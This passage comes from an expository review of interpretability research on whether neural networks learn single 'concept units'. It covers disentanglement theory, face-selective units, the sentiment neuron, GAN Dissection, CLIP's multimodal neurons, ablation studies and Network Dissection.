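Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers distributions that rotation alone would change, such as uniform ones. One can transform each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians, and transform the results back into uniform variables.

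The theorem doesn't rule out concept units. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that leads a particular model to favour one solution. But the argument above still needs the premise that something about the network or its training favours z over f(z), and that this preference suits the data.

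Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing methods supply such a preference. They used six methods, each with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random starts, on seven sets of simple images whose factors were known. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. They also found no reliable way to recognise a well-disentangled model without labels. The results concern a single family of autoencoders, but they suggest that a network is unlikely to separate the factors just because the data contain them.

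### What can favour one set of units

Sparsity can single out one of several otherwise equivalent codes. Suppose each picture contains one of two things, coded as (1, 0) or (0, 1). A penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values is then 1 per picture. A 45-degree rotation turns the two codes into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which raises the penalty to 1.41, so minimising it favours the original code. With Gaussian factors, the average penalty would be the same before and after the rotation.

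But sparsity works only if the network can't compute the transformations in Locatello et al.'s theorem, because they preserve the whole distribution of the code and therefore the average sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field's model meets this condition because it rebuilds each image patch as a weighted sum.

Le et al.'s pooling only partly determines which filters the network learns. If two filters belong to exactly the same pools, rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the sum of their squared responses unchanged, so the penalty stays the same. But because the penalty groups filters that respond to the same pictures, a pooling unit is a better candidate for a concept unit than a single filter. Local connections restrict the possible filters further, since a filter with an 18-by-18 window can't mix patterns that are further apart than that.

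Functions that act on each unit separately also affect what a single unit can store. If a layer replaces negative values with zero, it can't store u₂ in one unit, because u₂ is negative whenever z₁ is larger than z₂. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the tendency of activations to line up with single units to these functions, and proposes a way to measure this alignment in a given network.

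Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that each unit tracks exactly one factor under certain conditions. The factors and activations must be non-negative, there must be as many units as factors, and each unit's variance must be fixed. Training must also produce the network with the lowest energy (average squared activation) among those that are equally accurate.

Mixing factors is a disadvantage under these conditions because it raises a unit's average squared activation. Suppose two independent factors each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that tracks one factor has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of about 1.41, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3.

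Zhou and Klindt ran simulations with ten random starts. Units matched single factors only when the factors were sparse and non-negative and the activations were also non-negative. When either condition was missing, the networks recovered only mixtures of the factors. However, the theorem applies to networks trained with labels that depend on every factor. It helps explain why a network would give each factor its own unit, but not how it would find the factors without labels.

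In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a substantial fraction of the active units in a small network also each specialised in a single cluster of inputs. The data were artificial, and each cluster was confined to its own pair of input coordinates, so natural data may well produce fewer such units.

In an older experiment, *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, Li, Jia and Wang (2016) added a preference by hand. They divided the units of a layer into groups and made the units in each group compete, so that at most one could be active at a time. They trained the network with labels for broad categories only, but units in the next-to-last layer came to track narrower categories that had no labels. No such units appeared without the competition.

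### Ages, smiles and monkey neurons

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested whether the units of a network trained without labels correspond to single neurons in a monkey's brain. Their network was a β-VAE, a kind of autoencoder whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each unit of the code. The decoder works from random values drawn with that mean and spread. Training minimises

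reconstruction error + β · D,

where D measures how far the code is from independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A larger β puts more pressure on the units to be independent.

These are the same Gaussians as in the example above, so D alone can't favour age and smile over their mixtures. The noise, which the encoder adds to each unit separately, probably breaks the tie. Suppose rebuilding a face requires knowing its age to within 0.1 but its smile only to within 0.5. In the rotated code, the errors in u₁ and u₂ would have to be correlated to stay within those limits, and this encoder can't produce correlated noise.

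The recordings came from 159 face-selective neurons in area AM, a face-processing region, in two macaques that looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. Higgins and colleagues trained the networks on mirror images of the same photographs. They predicted each neuron's responses from a network's units, using a method that favours few non-zero weights. They then calculated an alignment score, which is 1 if a single unit has all the weight and low if the weight is spread evenly.

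The neurons don't score 1 even when compared with each other, because several of them respond to similar things. The team therefore used random subsets of the neurons to estimate the highest score a model could be expected to reach. The scores of the 51 β-VAEs did not differ reliably from those of the subsets (p = 0.43). All the other models scored lower, including ordinary autoencoders, a classifier trained with labels and a face model built largely by hand. Among 400 β-VAEs, those with better disentanglement also had higher alignment scores (correlation 0.96).

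The match was close enough to rebuild faces from the monkeys' brain activity. For 62 faces left out of training, the team estimated each unit's value from its best-matching neuron and ran the decoder on those values. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons for this, while the closest competing models needed 27 and 30 and produced pictures of similar or worse quality.

As a control, the team replaced the neurons with random mixtures of all 159, and the alignment scores fell sharply. This suggests that single neurons are special, but the control is rather crude. All the weights in the mixtures were positive, so each mixture was partly an average of the whole population, and the mixtures resembled each other much more than the real neurons did. A rotation would have been a fairer comparison.

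These results are good evidence that training without labels can produce particular units rather than arbitrary mixtures, because the neurons provide a standard that doesn't depend on human labels. They are weaker evidence that the units correspond to human concepts. When 300 people chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32.1 percent chose a unit's most popular label, compared with 11.8 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5 percent for the clearest unit to 10.9 percent for the least clear.

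The training images also explain much of the result, as they did in Lee et al.'s experiment. They were cropped, centred frontal views with neutral lighting and no strong expressions, so they differed mainly in the faces themselves. The units describe how faces vary, and nothing in the experiment required the network to tell faces from other objects. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the few factors they found can't describe faces fully. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, which applies similar networks to the human brain, notes that the learned factors don't seem to capture fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes and nose.

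### Face units before any training

Some selectivity for faces doesn't depend on learning. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and tested the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. They used greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In 100 such networks, an average of 250 units each, or 0.6 percent, responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures.

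The team used a threshold of P < 0.001 without correcting for the number of units tested, but chance alone would produce only about 43 significant differences, half of them in the wrong direction. The units also responded more to faces than to other pictures in four new sets of images, and less to faces with scrambled parts. Their average selectivity was comparable to that of face neurons in monkeys. A classifier that used 465 of these units detected faces almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

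The team also found units selective for other objects. Among the units whose preferred images they computed, 772 were selective for horns and 465 for faces. When they tested ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they found selective units for 39. These tended to be categories with simple, distinctive shapes, and pictures of each produced similar patterns of activity in the random network. A layer with tens of thousands of random units will probably contain some that happen to respond to such a pattern.

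Baek and colleagues then trained networks with labels on three image sets: ordinary ImageNet, a version with few faces, and ImageNet with an added face category. Training with the face category made the face units more selective than in the untrained network, while training on either of the other sets made them less selective. Even with the face category, the number of face-selective units fell from 4,267 to 3,585.

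This can be reconciled with Le et al.'s control, in which the best unit with random weights barely beat the rule of always answering "no", because the two studies used different tests. Baek et al. looked for a difference in average response between matched, centred pictures, whereas Le et al. required a correct answer for each picture in a varied collection. Random weights can produce a preference for faces, but in Le et al.'s network nearly all the improvement over always answering "no" on varied pictures came from training.

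### Objects learned from the names of scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a case between full labelling and none. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", but not with the objects in them.

For each of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, online workers looked at the parts of 60 photographs that activated it most, named what these parts had in common and marked the exceptions. By this test, 141 of the units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The network even had more object units than a network trained to classify objects, though that network had more units for parts of objects. The test didn't measure how many lamps the lamp units missed.

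An object might get its own units because it is common or because it helps identify scenes. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes, and of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the best clue. Beds, for example, are good evidence of bedrooms. When the team removed as much as possible from bedroom pictures without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87 percent of them.

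So the network mostly formed units for things that helped with its task, and how common they were mattered less. The same should hold without labels, where the task is to rebuild or predict the data. An object that helps predict the rest of a picture, or a word that helps predict the next one, should then be more likely to get a unit than something equally common that predicts nothing. The first premise would then be better stated in terms of usefulness for the task than "dominant factors", though a correlation in one supervised network is limited support for this.

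### Do separate networks form the same units?

If a network's data and design determine its units, networks that differ only in their random starting weights should end up with similar units. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tested this with four networks similar to AlexNet, all trained with labels and all between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accurate. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

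Some units had almost perfect counterparts in the other network, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Groups of units in the two networks often covered the same patterns but divided them up differently. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that one network might use six units for faces and another five, leaving one unit without a counterpart. We would expect this if training determines what information a layer represents more firmly than it determines what each unit represents.

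Even fewer units recur in language models trained on unlabelled text. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), an earlier comparison of five separately trained GPT-2 models found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons met its criterion for being universal, so most had no close counterpart in the other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the universal neurons tend to correspond to features people can interpret, so concept units may be among the more reproducible ones.

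de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared language models from six families using 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. The average was 0.27. When they first applied a random rotation to one model's activations, which replaces its units with mixtures, the average fell to 0.25.

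The drop occurred in all 12 pairs of models, so it is unlikely to be an accident. But the mixtures matched almost as well as the real units, so most of the agreement between models doesn't depend on single units. Two copies of one small model that differed only in their random start agreed somewhat better, at 0.30, and their agreement fell by about as much after the rotation. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and its mixtures matched better than the original units. They conclude that the units are "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor fully determined.

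*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that a hard task has few minimal solutions, so separate systems that solve it will tend to resemble each other. But similar performance doesn't guarantee similar units. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy, but the networks in these pairs still disagreed on an average of 3 percent of examples, and their internal activations had not converged. This fits Erhan et al.'s observation that early training examples have a lasting influence, and it means two equally good networks trained on the same data may not both contain a given concept unit.

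## What concept units have been found since, and do the networks use them?

Five years after Le et al. reported their face unit, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable. The OpenAI researchers found it in a network they had trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. The unit was a much better detector than the face unit, and holding it at a fixed value changed the tone of the text the network generated.

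Other researchers have intervened on units in networks that generate, describe and classify pictures. Some found that a few units matter a great deal, while others found that the most selective units matter no more than the rest.

### A unit for favourable reviews

The network reads text one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. After each byte, it updates the values of its units and assigns a probability to each possible next byte. Its error is low if it assigned a high probability to the byte that follows.

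Radford and colleagues trained a single layer of 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. At the end, the network's error was 1.12 bits per byte, so it typically gave the right byte a probability of about 0.46.

The network was recurrent, meaning that it carries its units' values forward from one step to the next. Each unit has a memory value c, which changes at step t according to

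cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ.

Here gₜ is new information, which the network computes from the latest byte and its previous state. The gates fₜ and iₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value the unit keeps and how much of the new information it adds. If fₜ stays at 0.99 and the unit adds nothing, a value of 1 is still 0.37 after 100 bytes, so a unit can hold information over many words.

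To test what the network had learned, the team ran labelled texts through it and recorded the 4,096 values at the end of each text, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a simple classifier,

p(favourable) = sigmoid(b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ),

with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights |wⱼ|. This penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and a closer look led them to the sentiment unit. As with the face unit, the researchers needed labels to find it.

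They tested the unit on IMDB film reviews, half of which are favourable.

| Method | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Sentiment unit with a threshold | 92.30% |
| Classifier using all 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Strong earlier method trained with labels | 91.87% |
| Best earlier method, which also used unlabelled reviews | 94.09% |

On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this accuracy corresponds to an informedness of 0.85, compared with at most 0.72 for the face unit. Adding all the other units raises accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this one unit contains almost all the information the network keeps about sentiment.

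They called it an open question why the network represents sentiment so cleanly. One suggestion was that sentiment helps predict what a reviewer writes next, which fits the view that networks form units for things that help with their task. Another was that the gates favour single units because they act on each unit's memory separately. The choice of data also helped. The team picked a very large collection of product reviews because they wanted a network that represents sentiment.

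Finally, Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews with the sentiment unit fixed at 1 or −1. It wrote praise at 1, such as "Best hammock ever!", and complaints at −1, although some of the complaints contained favourable sentences. The researchers suggest that these sentences reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This is direct evidence that the network uses the unit to generate text, because the team changed nothing else. But they published only a few random samples and didn't count how often the text had the intended tone, so we don't know how large or reliable the effect is.

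### Weaker results outside product reviews

The network did worse on texts and tasks less similar to its training data. These scores are for classifiers that could use all 4,096 units.

| Test | The review network | Strongest method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Sentiment of sentences from product reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 94.6% | 95.5% |
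| Positive or negative opinion (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |

The fourth row is the most surprising, because the sentiment unit seems to do something close to telling positive from negative opinions. The network may have learned how reviewers express approval, which is narrower than positive opinion in general.

On Yelp, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and then rose by little more than one point as the number of examples grew 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviews discuss topics such as hospitality and location, which product reviews don't. The network did worst at judging how closely two sentences are related in meaning. On sentences describing images and videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgements, compared with 0.87 for the best method.

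### What happens without the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether sentiment is confined to one unit by training classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all the units except that one.

| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences (SST) | Short film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
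|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. The other units must therefore carry nearly all the information about sentiment that the classifier needs.

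Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most beat the sentiment unit. A random group has only a 2.4 percent chance of including that unit, so its presence can't explain the result. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since each could combine 100 numbers. It still shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the network, much as Huang and colleagues found when they combined random neurons in GPT-2 XL.

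Radford et al.'s inference from the 0.58 points was therefore mistaken. A second thermometer in a room adds little to what the first one shows, but it still contains information about the temperature. The sentiment unit is unusual because it carries so much of the information about sentiment by itself.

But these results don't show that the network can work without the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's inputs but left it running in the network, so it may have given the other units some of their information about sentiment at earlier steps. A stricter test would hold the unit at zero while the network processes the text, then train a classifier on the other units.

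They also found that the network's final values depend heavily on how a text ends. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence lowered the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. On full-length film reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 percent, about the same as guessing. A classifier that used each unit's average value over the whole text scored 89.13 and 89.73 percent in the same two tests. This fits Radford et al.'s description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, so its final value summarises a review well mainly when the review ends in the tone it had throughout.

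When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, it again formed a strongly predictive sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign, so high values meant an unfavourable review. A reproduction by the chip company Nvidia had the same reversal. Such a unit is therefore not an accident of a single training run, although many units in other networks have no close counterpart after retraining.

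### Trees and doors in an image generator

The clearest measurements of what concept units do come from *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator, in turn, learns to make its pictures harder to distinguish from real ones.

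The team studied generators, each trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. People had therefore sorted the photographs by scene, but the training used no labels for the trees, doors or tables in them.

Bau and colleagues count a whole feature map as one unit, so each unit has an activation at every position in the picture. They used a separate network to mark the objects in the generated pictures, then measured how well each unit's active area overlapped with each kind of object, as in Network Dissection.

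One unit in the dining-room generator matched tables with an overlap score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. In total, 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a unit causes an object to appear. The team therefore switched sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed high value. They measured the average causal effect,

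(share of pixels showing the object with the units on − share with them off) / usual share.

For example, suppose trees normally cover 20 percent of the pixels, but 30 percent with a set of units on and 5 percent with it off. The effect is then (30 − 5)/20 = 1.25. Trying every possible set of units would take far too long, so the team used gradient-based optimisation to find a small set with a large effect.

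In the conference-room generator, switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or the windows. Switching off the sets chosen for tables and chairs only made these objects smaller and sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove if it nearly always appears in that type of scene, because the generator has not learned to produce the scene without it.

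Switching units on had an effect only in suitable places. Switching on 20 door units at one spot in a church picture could add a door to a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The door's size, material and style matched the building. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree, so later layers must be able to cancel their effect.

The team also found units that produced visible flaws. A person could pick out 20 of them in about ten minutes by looking at the ten pictures that most activated each unit. The team generated 10,000 pictures that strongly activated these units and compared those pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the two sets are statistically more alike.

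| Units switched off | Distance from real photographs | Share of judgements that the changed picture was more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 "flaw" units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control with random units shows that the improvement came from these particular units. The improvement is probably smaller for ordinary pictures, since the team measured it on pictures where the flaw units were very active.

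Names based on top examples again proved unreliable sometimes. People who saw the 20 pictures that most activated one unit in the living-room generator called it a sofa unit, but the automatic method matched it to ceilings across 1,000 pictures. Raters accepted 149 of 154 automatic names for units that people had also found easy to describe.

These experiments show that a generator trained without object labels can use particular units to produce particular objects. The evidence is stronger for small groups of units than for single units, because the team found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit and chose the groups for their large effect.

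### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues looked for concept units in CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. They are trained on captioned pictures from the internet to give a high matching score to a picture and its own caption, and low scores to other combinations.

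One unit on the image side responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to pictures of the written word "spider". It resembles the human cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. Goh and colleagues also found units for emotions, seasons, regions of the world and styles of art. In a random sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76 percent interpretable. Another 18 percent responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6 percent.

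The 76 percent figure is based on the researchers' own impressions of synthetic pictures, top photographs and top words, so it is weak evidence of how well the units detect anything. The researchers tested a few units more carefully. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images from across its full activation range and sorted them by hand. More than 90 percent of the images that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower activations, the unit also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues note that this kind of test measures precision and can't show how many pictures of Trump the unit misses.

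Most concepts have no unit of their own. Goh and colleagues say that CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by combinations of units. Trump was the only person for whom they found a unit in every version of the model. Every version had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP can often recognise when a photograph is from San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco unit and no obvious combination of units, such as "California" and "city", that represented it.

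To see how units contribute to a match, Goh and colleagues approximated CLIP's matching score as

score = xᵀWy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x lists the activations of the image units, y is the code for the text, and W is a table of weights. For a given text, Wy assigns a weight to each image unit. The words "I feel bored" give high weights to a unit for relaxation and a unit for grumpiness, so a picture that activates both will match well.

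To check this, they started from a blank picture and artificially raised the activation of the top unit for each emotion word they presented. The score for that word rose, so CLIP's matching score depends on these units, though the check doesn't show how much worse the model would do without them.

### Whether captions count as labels

Whether CLIP was trained without labels is debatable. Nobody gave it a fixed list of categories, and people wrote the captions for their own purposes. But a caption for a picture of Spider-Man often contains his name, and training then pushes the image network to distinguish that picture from others whose captions don't mention him.

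The Spider-Man unit is more like a cat unit in a hidden layer of a labelled classifier than like Le et al.'s face unit, because people's names for things were part of the training error, even if they came as free text. Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's abstract visual units as a natural result of aligning vision with language. They saw similar units in an experimental version, but it too was trained on captions, whose text it learned to predict. These units show that a network can form concept units without a list of categories, but not that it could do so from pictures alone.

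### Mistaking a dog for a pizza

Because many of CLIP's units respond to written words as well as objects, writing on a picture can mislead the model. Goh and colleagues placed the same word eight times on photographs from ImageNet and counted how often CLIP's top answer changed to their target category. Before they added the words, CLIP classified 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly.

| Words added | Intended wrong answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
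|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

In one example, CLIP rated "chihuahua" as the most likely label for a photograph of a chihuahua. After the team added the word "pizza" to the photograph, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 percent.

The team found some of these words by looking for units that respond to both an object and a piece of text. A unit that responds to piggy banks, for instance, also responds to "$$$" and "cheap". The units were thus useful for predicting how the model would fail, but this is weaker evidence that the errors pass through those particular units, because adding a word to a picture changes many activations at once. One could test this by adding the word while holding the unit at the value it had before.

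### Do selective units matter more than others?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that switching off a highly selective unit generally does no more damage than switching off an unselective one. It should do more if networks depend on their concept units.

They studied three image classifiers, all trained with labels: one for MNIST (handwritten digits), one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and one for ImageNet (photographs). For each unit (again a whole feature map in the convolutional networks), they calculated the class-conditional mean selectivity described earlier. They then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's overall error on test images rose.

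In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by switching it off was 0.095, so there was almost no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others.

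Morcos and colleagues also found that, among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images coped better with losing units than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels were especially fragile. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to losing units and made their units less selective.

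They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods such as Erhan et al.'s activation maximisation may mislead people about how a network works. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for the output categories, so they didn't know whether the result applied to units for other features, such as wheels or fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy averaged over all categories hides the damage from removing a unit. They used classifiers for ImageNet and for Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the Places network responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls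 lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points.

The overall change is small because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the effect a little, since a few will always lose some accuracy by chance. But the categories that lost the most matched what the units seemed to respond to. In another test, the team removed the five most important units for a category, and accuracy on it fell by 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

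### How both findings can be true

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it affects overall accuracy, but they found it a fairly good guide to the largest loss of accuracy in any single category. A hypothetical network with 100 equally common categories shows how both can be true.

| Unit | Effect of switching it off | Loss in overall accuracy | Largest loss in one category |
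|---|---|---|---|
| Selective "bed" unit | 30 points lost in one category | 0.3 points | 30 points |
| Unselective edge unit | 1 point lost in every category | 1 point | 1 point |

Judged by overall accuracy, the edge unit is more important. For someone who wants to recognise bedrooms, the bed unit is.

This arithmetic doesn't explain all of Morcos et al.'s results. In a network with ten categories, losing 30 points in one category would lower overall accuracy by 3 points, which should be easy to see. For the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, part of the explanation is probably that all the later layers depend on unselective units in the early layers. Redundancy may be another part, because if several units carry the same information, removing one of them does little harm.

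*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) supports both explanations. Some units in the network it examined mattered for most categories, some only for particular ones, and some for none. The network withstood a good deal of damage because different units represented some of the same features. Its performance could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original level even after it lost about 80 percent of the filters in its most important layers.

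How much damage an ablation does also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that in the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero. A small effect from one kind of ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

These experiments don't show the stronger claim that selective units are harmful. Networks with less selective units performed better, but batch normalisation changes many other things about a network, and those could explain the improvement. Zhou et al.'s results show that a network with selective units often relies on them for particular categories, but not that a network needs to have such units.

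Both groups tested networks trained with labels, where each category has its own output and its accuracy is easy to measure. The image generators, which were trained without object labels, behaved similarly. When Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units in the church generator, the trees shrank or vanished while the buildings remained.

### Units in language models

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) applied this kind of intervention to a model trained only on text. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. When it received pictures, some of its units responded to particular things in them, and changing those units' activations could remove the corresponding concepts from the captions it wrote. This suggests that concept units are not peculiar to older architectures, since transformers lack the sentiment network's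 gated memory.

We still shouldn't assume that every current model has a sentiment unit like Radford et al.'s. De Varda and colleagues found that single units in different language models match each other only slightly better than random mixtures do. In vision, Colin and colleagues studied directions in DINOv2 and DINOv3 instead of units. Neither result shows what a model loses when a unit is switched off.

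The percentages from the older networks can't be applied to a current language model, which has far more units than the sentiment network and learns from far more varied text. It has more room for redundant copies, and any one concept makes up a smaller share of its data. Overall prediction error would therefore be an even poorer measure of how much the model uses a single unit than overall accuracy was in the Places network. A useful ablation would measure the error separately on text that involves the concept and on other text, and compare the results with those from switching off random units in the same layer.

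## Is a single unit the right place to look?

Researchers look for a concept unit by checking a layer's units one at a time. They could also check weighted sums of the layer's activations, where each choice of weights defines a direction. A direction might track a concept better than any single unit does, and single units might be no more meaningful than random directions.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that random directions in activation space look just as meaningful as single units. Erhan, whose group had introduced activation maximisation four years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

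### Random directions with meaningful pictures

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for the picture x. The activation of unit i is φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v. For example, if three units have the activations 2, 0 and 1, the first unit's value is 2, and v = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6) gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.8. For a number of units and random directions, the team picked the pictures with the highest values from a set not used in training.

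In a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole.

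The evidence is some rows of pictures that the team judged by eye, without using raters or measuring how many pictures fitted each description. The observation is probably right, since Bolukbasi and colleagues later found patterns about equally often in the top sentences for BERT's neurons and for random directions. But it may only show that the top examples for any direction tend to resemble each other. In that case, units could still be special in ways that top examples don't reveal.

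### Adversarial cars

Szegedy and colleagues also used Le et al.'s network, which they called QuocNet, to produce adversarial examples, but they did not include it in this comparison. Adversarial examples are pictures with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

For a picture x and a wrong answer l, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

f(x + r) = l,

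where f is the classifier and every pixel of x + r must stay between 0 and 1. In AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on this scale, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It was enough to make the network classify a range of other pictures as ostriches.

Le et al.'s network does not output categories, so the team trained a classifier to recognise cars from the features in the network's last layer, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They then altered photographs that the classifier had recognised as cars until it no longer did.

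Training without labels therefore doesn't protect a network's features from such changes. On MNIST, the team could still fool a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, although this took somewhat larger changes (0.086) than for two networks trained with labels (0.058 and 0.065). The car experiment doesn't show whether Le et al.'s face unit is any better than a random direction, because the classifier could draw on the whole last layer.

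### How well a unit overlaps with a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual check with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels that show them.

As in the later work on image generators, a unit here is a whole feature map. For each unit k, the method sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. It then enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks the area Mₖ where the unit is above its threshold. If L_c is the area that shows concept c, the score is

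IoU = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|,

where the sums run over the pictures. The name stands for "intersection over union". If a unit is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and 80 of these coincide, the score is 80/(100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25.

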